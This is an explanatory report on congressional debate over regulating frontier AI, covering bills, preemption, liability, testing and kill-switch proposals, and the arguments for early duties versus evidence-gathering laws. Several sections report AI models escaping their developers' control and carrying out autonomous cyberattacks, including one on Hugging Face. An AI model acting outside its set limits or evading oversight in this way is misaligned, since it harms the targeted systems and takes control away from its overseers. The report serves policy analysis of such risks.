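# How Congress decides to act on the risks of advanced AI before they are fully understood

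## What Congress can do about AI and what it has done so far

The United States Congress has debated the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. As of early December 2026, it has passed no comprehensive law on AI safety, although members have written several bills to create one. Experts still disagree about how large the dangers are and how to measure them, so members have to choose a policy before these questions are settled. Some members want to impose binding duties on AI companies now, and some want to start with laws that gather evidence. Others want Congress to hold back, and still others want to halt the most advanced work.

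### Frontier models, compute thresholds and kinds of risk

Most of the safety bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models can write software, answer hard questions in biology and, increasingly, operate a computer on their own for hours as "agents". Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these companies are usually called frontier developers.

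"Most capable" is a poor legal test, because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. Drafters therefore tend to use a compute threshold, so that the law applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. Some 30,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about three months to reach that threshold. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training.

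A developer knows in advance how many operations it will use to train a model, and an auditor can check that number against hardware records. A threshold based on it also excludes universities and small firms. But the number is only a proxy for a model's ability. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of its ability, so a threshold fixed in statute will become outdated. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let a Commerce Department official update the threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, another House bill in the tracker, would leave the Commerce secretary to set the thresholds by regulation.

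Legislators are concerned about three kinds of harm. The first is misuse, where a person uses a model to make a biological weapon, for example, or to break into a power grid. The second is loss of control, where a system acts outside the limits its developer set. This worry was largely theoretical in Congress until July 2026, when an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third is wider social harm, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, lost jobs and chatbots that befriend children. Only a handful of the many bills that Steptoe lists deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning roughly dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, though each bill sets its own threshold. Far more deal with social harm, which already has victims whom members can meet.

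### The tools

Congress can investigate without passing legislation. A committee may hold hearings, ask a company for documents and, if it refuses, issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, started with a milder step in September 2026 by sending OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By then, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with its own subpoena power. Both chambers took a more confrontational approach in the first days of December, when they questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely. Such inquiries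 can obtain facts that no outside researcher could, but they cannot force a company to change a model.

Funding is a slower tool. Congress normally authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another, so an authorized program can still do very little. An office can also be weak if it has no basis in statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up on its own authority. A bill to establish the institute in law cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. Congress has given an office of this kind no power to compel developers to hand over models, and a later administration can reshape or close it without anyone's approval. Many current proposals therefore begin by creating an office or naming a department. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would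 establish an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, while a bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would place testing in the Energy Department.

Congress can also impose duties directly and penalize violations. According to Steptoe, civil penalties in the FRONTIER Act run up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million under the provisions that let the Commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. Statutes of this type usually state the duty in general terms and leave an agency to write the detailed rules, which takes time. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, a House draft of December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

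Congress can also let injured people sue AI developers. This gives developers a reason to take care even where no regulator has written a rule, though a suit comes after the harm. Members have proposed both expanding and limiting liability. Steptoe lists two Senate bills: the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for harm their systems cause, and the RISE Act, which would give certain developers immunity if they met set conditions. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

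Finally, federal law can displace, or "preempt", state law. Several states have already legislated on frontier models, so a federal act that preempted their laws could leave developers with fewer duties than before if its own requirements were weak. Congress can also lift its own rules. A bill in both chambers would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or agree to delay a high-risk model.

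### Drafts, bills and laws

Much of what reaches the news as "AI legislation" has no formal standing. A discussion draft is a text that members publish to invite comment. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that members have not yet introduced such a draft as a bill. A member introduces a bill by filing it in the House or Senate. The bill gets a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stay. A bill that leaves committee must pass both chambers in identical words, and in the Senate it normally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president can then sign or veto it, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto.

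The best-known House proposal has changed considerably since its release. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. The 269-page draft had the backing of four other members and came days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that drew heavy criticism. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft. Instead, on July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill would preempt only state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk. In a statement published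 by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, credited the change to comments from researchers and civil society groups. By December, Trahan had released a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

A bill that has not become law lapses when a Congress ends. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill still pending then must start again in the next one.

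### From the 2023 hearings to the bills of December 2026

Congress first took up the subject in earnest on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published an outline of a licensing system that September.

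Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred to educate his colleagues first. Between September and December 2023, he and three other senators held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates. One covered long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios". The forums led to a May 2024 roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI and left the writing of laws to the committees.

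Four other senators had already published a framework on extreme risks in April 2024. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) wanted to prevent AI from helping people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Their framework would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model, protect it against theft and obtain a license before releasing it. The senators left open who should be in charge, and their options included a new agency and an existing department. They turned the framework into a bill that December, but it lapsed when the Congress ended days later. Also that December, a bipartisan House task force of 24 members published a report with 89 recommendations, most of them incremental.

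In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first bill of the 119th Congress that would make evaluation of the most advanced AI models compulsory. The Energy Department would test the models, including for loss of control. Hawley later argued that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that Congress should make sure it continued.

On July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

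In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. People close to the talks said the urgency came largely from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. The senators discussed giving developers a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the Commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

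Congress did not pass broad AI legislation in time for the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support and reported that the president had called the issue a "hoax". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for his kill-switch bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch. Under that procedure, a bill passes at once unless a senator objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything larger "would be impossible" before the election.

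The November midterms gave Democrats the majority in both chambers from January. Since then members have been drafting legislation as much for the next Congress as for this one. A bipartisan group is forming a House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues call these two bills the strongest and most comprehensive so far. They write that, with Trahan's revision, there are now three serious proposals,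 each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

A Democratic majority is not enough to make any of them law, because Trump can veto them and the Senate's 60-vote rule lets a determined minority block them. It is harder to predict how firmly the president would resist than it was in September, because the White House has begun to press developers itself and has given them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

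### What Congress has enacted

Congress has passed AI laws for purposes other than regulating advanced models. The National AI Initiative Act, enacted in January 2021 as part of that year's defense bill, coordinated federal research and directed the government's standards institute to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on May 19, 2025, made it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. It places no new duty on the companies that train the models. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective tracker.

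Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members use it to carry measures that would stall on their own. Trump signed the most recent act, for fiscal year 2026, on December 18, 2025. It requires the Defense Department to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, write security requirements for AI contractors, and form a steering committee on more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most intellectual work). These provisions apply to the military and its suppliers. Attempts to add a general preemption of state AI laws failed.

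Its successor for fiscal year 2027 was still pending in early December, though the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had reported its version on June 16 and the House had passed the bill on July 22. No federal statute currently requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk before releasing it, or to tell the government if it loses control of one.

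## The case for binding safety duties now

The members of Congress who want to bind frontier developers now do not claim to know how large the risks are. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal acknowledge their uncertainty in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, their bill for compulsory testing. According to a "sense of Congress" clause near its start, a statement of opinion with no legal force, rapidly advancing AI brings "both opportunities and significant risks", and the country must set up a testing program "to generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". The clause gives no estimate of those risks, and the sponsors think Congress can justify compulsory duties without one.

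Sponsors of later bills give similar reasons. Schiff's release on his MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Press releases tend to combine several arguments, and it helps to separate them because evidence that refutes one may not affect another. Some are claims about how AI behaves, some are claims about how companies and legislatures behave, and others are judgements about who may impose a risk on whom.

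### Harm too large to learn from

Congress usually regulates after a disaster. It passed the drug safety law of 1938 after a medicine that its maker had never tested for toxicity killed more than 100 people. Supporters of early duties doubt that Congress can wait for a disaster before regulating AI. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman testified, Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalls hearing "for years" about an existential threat to humankind.

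The argument for acting now is that trial and error works only when society can survive and reverse its errors. An AI disaster might kill too many people, or leave a system running that nobody can switch off, so Congress has to set the rules before the first one. Whether AI could do harm on this scale is a factual question that experts dispute. How much a country should give up to avoid a small chance of an irreversible loss is a value judgement, and people who agree on the odds can still disagree about it. The argument would fail if the damage were likely to come in stages, with time to respond between them, or if the proposed duties did nothing to lower the odds of disaster.

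The bills also cover disasters far smaller than human extinction. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Congress has learned from disasters of about that size. After a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, Congress passed a law in 2010 that raised the experience airline pilots need. So the claim that nobody could learn afterwards supports only part of what the FRONTIER Act covers. For the rest, its sponsors need the more ordinary argument that prevention costs less than the harm. They might add that a developer cannot tell in advance whether an accident will stop at 50 victims, which is plausible but hard to show.

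### Fast models and slow laws

Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said "the window to get AI policy right is closing" and wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Schiff also writes that the technology is moving far faster than people first assumed. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), reported that in late 2024 the public knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as looking things up and making images, and that now, two years later, frontier models solve complex problems on their own.

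The argument for acting now is that models change within months, while a statute takes years to pass and longer to take effect. If Congress waits until the evidence is complete, its rules will come too late for the models they were meant to govern. The claim that Congress is slow has good support. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking the leadership for a vote nearly a year after introducing their bill. Even if Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act on the day the draft appeared, its 18-month delay would keep most of its duties from applying until June 2028.

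The FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called that "fast for Congress on anything" in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. But passing a bill takes longer than introducing one.

Congress can also act quickly when it is frightened. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Solender notes that the two parties now work together most often during crises. If members could count on that, they could wait, but supporters of early action reply that a law written in six weeks after an attack gets little scrutiny. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act for taking up the problem "before a crisis forces the question".

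The speed of AI development also makes drafting difficult, since a rule written today may fit the models of 2028 badly. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the energy secretary propose a new definition to replace its compute threshold, but the definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Every update would therefore depend on Congress, whose slowness is the reason for acting early.

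### Incidents as warnings

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill predates the attack on Hugging Face by about ten months, but the attack has strengthened the case for it. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to the country's computer systems, according to Solender. Schiff calls such events "harbingers". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the danger as "no longer theoretical".

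This is an inference from small failures to large ones. Models have already escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' systems. Later models will be more capable and have access to more, so the same kind of failure will do more damage unless somebody intervenes. The record supports the first premise, and the second is very likely true. The last step is doubtful, because developers also learn from failures and may get better at controlling models as the models improve. The argument would fail if incidents became rarer or milder as models grew more capable.

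The case for binding safety duties would be weaker, but would still stand, if investigators traced the incidents to careless testing. Hawley called OpenAI's test "reckless" in his letter to the company, as LaCasse reported. Reckless conduct by a company more directly justifies rules on how companies run tests than rules on what models may do. The senators' letter to the leadership also concerns only attacks on computer systems, and a model's ability to break into a server is weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons.

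Lieu's release gives a second example, in which officials wanted to stop a model but had no statute made for the purpose. It states that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration what public process and standards it uses when it decides to restrict a model. They argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Schiff's office, that clear standards would strengthen national security and preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models. If the government already restricts models under laws written for other purposes, a statute would constrain officials as well as developers, which may be the argument most likely to persuade people who distrust regulators.

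### Companies as judges of their own safety

Rep. Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal told the leadership that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", and Schiff told them that unenforceable voluntary commitments "will not cut it". In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations called for the government, not the companies, to set safety standards. They wrote that transparency alone would keep falling short and that companies had not been fully open about how they lost control of unreleased models.

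The unstated premise is that a developer profits from an early release, while strangers bear much of the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders cannot correct for this because the developer also holds most of the information. Somebody without a stake in the release should therefore set the rules and check compliance. Members of Congress could test these claims by looking at whether companies keep their safety promises when it costs them money, and whether they disclose their failures promptly. The case also rests on a value judgement, since many people would object to a private company deciding how much risk the public should run even if the company decided well.

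Jacobs's line is too strong as a statement about American industry. The brokerage business largely polices itself through FINRA, a private body that writes rules for brokers and fines them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. It is accurate to say that dangerous industries rarely police themselves without government backing. That still leaves room for a good deal of private auditing, which several of the bills rely on. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, put the case more mildly. She said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use, with outsiders checking the work.

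The companies now ask for rules too. LaCasse reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". One reading is that a company can be careful without falling behind only if the law makes its rivals careful as well. A less generous reading is that the largest developers want rules that small competitors cannot meet. Schiff warns against using regulation "to lock in monopolies".

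Wimbish and Dayen (2026) are more suspicious still. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, they suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through their investors' money, and they ask why anyone should panic when existing laws would do. They accept that the companies need policing but deny that Congress needs to pass a new law to do it. Their objection has some force for fraud, monopoly and harm to consumers, but less for catastrophic risk, where existing law contains no testing duty to enforce and a lawsuit afterwards would be a poor remedy.

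### The comparison with social media

Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by saying that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had failed to seize the moment. Schiff made the same point three years later: "We failed on social media (and still are)." He argued that the past decade showed what happens when Congress does nothing and leaves technology companies to regulate themselves, and he counted foreign interference online among the failures.

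One argument for acting now compares AI to social media. Congress left social media companies alone while they were small. By the time the harm was plain, the companies were rich, billions of people depended on them and reform had become very hard. On this view, AI is still at the early stage, so Congress should act before the same thing happens. A critic could dispute this history or AI's similarity to social media.

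The history is less settled than Schiff implies. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage depression social media caused. Many people in the industry draw the opposite lesson, crediting the light rules of the 1990s with America's lead in internet companies. Congress also had the evidence for years and still failed to act, so a lack of early warning does not explain the failure. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the bill died in the House, where members disagreed over free speech among other things. Early action on AI could face the same disagreements.

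Social media harmed users gradually and in public view, and their parents could describe the harm to a committee. AI companions that befriend children closely fit this pattern. A stolen model or an engineered virus does not, because there might be no long period of visible, moderate harm during which Congress fails to act.

The law also differs in a way that favors supporters. As Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) explains, the First Amendment shields social media platforms from a duty of care over the speech their algorithms direct to users, but AI companies' legal protection is unclear. Duties to test a model or guard it against theft are even further from regulating speech. Congress may therefore find frontier AI easier to regulate than social media, which makes the comparison a weaker prediction but strengthens the case for trying. The comparison is most useful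 as a reminder that companies become harder to regulate as they grow, and it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Testing as a way to find out

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal treat Congress's limited understanding of AI, which opponents of early rules often cite as a reason not to regulate, as a reason to start testing now. Their bill's declared purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights", so that regulators can base their decisions on testing. The Energy Department would have to start the program within 90 days of enactment and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results. It would update the plan every year. In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

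This argument assumes that developers have the facts Congress needs, that they won't volunteer all of them, and that tests can reveal them. If all three assumptions are true, uncertainty is a reason to make testing mandatory. Other sponsors apply the same reasoning to different kinds of information. Lieu and Moran would require developers to report incidents and keep forensic records, "so we actually learn from failures". According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors.

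This argument depends less than any of the others on what a member of Congress believes about AI. A member who thinks the danger is small can support it to find out whether that is true. The argument depends instead on whether voluntary cooperation would produce the same information and whether the tests work.

The technical premise is the weaker of the two. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules. It found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. In its view, the requirements have to be met in sequence, and nobody has taken the early steps. If that is right, a law could compel developers to run tests from which Congress learns little, and good results might falsely reassure members.

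Supporters can answer that testers develop methods by working on real models, and that they need legal access to do so. This argument seems right about access, but it is less convincing as a reason to make release depend on the test results. The Risk Evaluation Act bars a developer from deploying a model unless it takes part in the program and hands over the materials the secretary requests, which may include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The bill sets no passing grade, so it is milder than Reason's description of it as requiring "testing and approval" before deployment. An official could still hold up a release by asking for more and more material, since a developer that deployed without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

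### Different worries behind the same votes

Hawley's first concern is for workers and families. He wrote that Congress cannot let American jobs "take a back seat to AI", according to Reason, which considers fears of imminent job losses overblown. The same week, he introduced the AI LEAD Act to let parents sue when AI products harm their children. Blumenthal objects to companies rushing unsafe products to market. Their joint bill covers both men's concerns. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries, as well as "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

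Other Republicans approach the subject out of concern for national strength or suspicion of Washington. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Scott Franklin of Florida liked that the bill would spare small companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Moran, who wants AI to keep advancing, speaks of "stewardship", a word with religious overtones for many conservatives. Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Jacobs also wants to leave states free to act, but her reason is that they could adopt stronger protections than Congress does.

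Democrats talk more about corporate power and public safety, but they also mention jobs and foreign rivals. When Trahan released her June draft with Obernolte, she said national security, safety and the workforce were under threat, according to Roll Call. Schiff wants any discussion of regulation to cover employment, the tax code and energy costs, and he does not want to lose ground to China. The ARI letter shows a similar range outside Congress. Its signers include Public Citizen and Common Cause, both on the left, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

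A coalition like this can get a bill introduced and then split over its definitions. A model that put a million people out of work would not count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, so Hawley could vote for that bill without addressing his main complaint. The definition in his own bill is too broad, because it is hard to see how an Energy Department official would measure one model's effect on "healthy labor markets".

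### Whether the reasoning proves too much

An opponent can accept most of this argument and still object that it would justify regulating any technology that enough people fear. Most new technologies develop faster than Congress legislates, and their makers usually have an interest in playing down the dangers. Early accidents are common, and someone can always imagine a worse one. If that is enough to justify binding duties, Congress can always cite its ignorance of a technology's risks as a reason to regulate.

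The history of genetic engineering supports the objection. In the 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some of them warned that the work might create new diseases. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The feared accidents did not happen, and a large industry grew out of the research. But from 1976 the National Institutes of Health imposed safety guidelines on the researchers it funded, and it relaxed those guidelines as experience accumulated. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so no federal funder has similar power over them.

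The objection is partly correct, because the points about slow laws, self-policing and social media would apply to almost any new industry. Only the possible size of the harm, the record of incidents and the warnings of the people who build AI set it apart. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Whitesides's office. A member of Congress who doubts both the incidents and the warnings has little reason to treat AI differently from other software.

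The sponsors usually reply that they keep the duties narrow so that a mistake would do little harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has tiers based on a developer's spending on AI over the preceding 36 months, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in such spending would need a safety framework and an annual audit. Hammond defends the bill because it would regulate a handful of companies and "leave the rest of the ecosystem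 alone".

The reply fits Hawley and Blumenthal's bill less well. Reason reports that Dean Ball, then Hammond's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill has no revenue or spending test. It covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a model above the compute threshold, so it could apply to a small firm that reworked a large open model. As computing gets cheaper, more companies would cross that threshold.

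The program in that bill would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Such a deadline answers the charge of permanent regulation by forcing members to look at the evidence again, but they may renew the program out of habit. Congress passed several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act as temporary measures, then extended them repeatedly before letting them lapse in 2020, more than 18 years later.

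## The case for gathering evidence first through law

Hawley and Blumenthal would have a single program both collect evidence and delay releases. Other members of Congress and many academics would separate those jobs, and want Congress to start with laws that bring out evidence about the risks. Developers would have to report accidents and publish how they manage risks, government testers would get more money, and employees and outside researchers who find problems would get legal protection. Limits on what companies may build or release would come later, where the evidence supports them.

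The case for gathering evidence first is still a case for binding law, since a company that concealed an accident would face a penalty. But a member of Congress who accepts it can consistently vote for mandatory incident reports and against pre-release approval.

### The evidence dilemma

The argument starts from what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this survey of research, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules and then be stuck with them, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The first edition, published in January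 2025, also said that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

The dilemma is worse for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future AI abilities, researchers rely on laboratory studies, modeling and theory.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, and a member of Congress could cite their dilemma in favor of acting or of waiting. Supporters of evidence-gathering laws respond that some mistakes do much more harm than others. If Congress requires government permission for every frontier model and the danger proves small, the country loses useful products or gets them late. If Congress requires only accident reports, a small danger means that companies have wasted some staff time, and a large one means that Congress gets a warning. This argument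 fails if the danger is both large and near, because the reports might then come too late for Congress to prevent a disaster.

### Policy that uses evidence and produces it

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known academic statement of this position. Twenty scholars published it in *Science* in July 2025. Its central claim is that scientific understanding should inform policy "and policy should accelerate evidence generation" (quoted in Beckwith, 2025, *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*).

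The first half of that claim has had support in both parties for years. Paul Ryan, a Republican, and Patty Murray, a Democrat, sponsored the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence about their own work. The second half is more useful to Congress because it gives members something to do before scientists agree. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that people in different areas of AI policy accept different kinds of evidence as credible. In medicine, officials often want a randomized trial, but researchers can't run one to study a catastrophe.

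Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, had worked out much of the detail a month earlier in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report because he wanted scholars to suggest a sounder approach than SB 1047, a state bill he had vetoed in September 2024 that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The report takes no position on any particular bill. Its guiding phrase is "trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control. It argues that government should draw on developers' expertise, because they know their own models best, but that outsiders must be able to check their claims.

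The California report defines evidence broadly, counting historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The definition matters because a legislator who counts only past harm can never have enough evidence about a harm that has not yet occurred.

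Two of the historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues discuss concern companies that knew more than they admitted. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' private research confirmed it. In public the companies stressed the uncertainty, and the first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to show that outsiders had no reliable way to find out what the companies knew, and they are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

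The cases are good evidence that a company may hide a danger it has found. They are less useful as a guide when the company itself is unsure, as developers of frontier models often are. Doctors could also count lung cancers without the tobacco industry's help, but outside researchers have no similar independent source of evidence about what an unreleased model can do.

### Ways to get at the facts

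The most direct way to gather evidence through law is to require developers to disclose it. In 2024 researchers scored 14 major developers on how much they reveal. The average score was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for what happens once people use the models. The California report predicts that disclosure will cost little, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use. It also advises legislators to ask for facts rather than opinions, since American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

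Outside researchers can use most major models, but the companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires. A researcher who shows that a model will help with something dangerous may lose their account or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing like the one that people who look for software flaws already have. Congress could write this protection into law for very little money.

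Employees of AI developers see things that outsiders cannot. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law, but a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy therefore suggests that legislators consider covering a wider range of conduct, perhaps including any risk that an employee reports in good faith.

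Supporters of this approach cite aviation as a model for reporting accidents. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects confidential reports of near misses for the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. A reporting law has to settle which events count, what reports must contain, who must file them and who can read them, all of which takes time. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A law meant to produce early evidence about AI could lose years in the same way.

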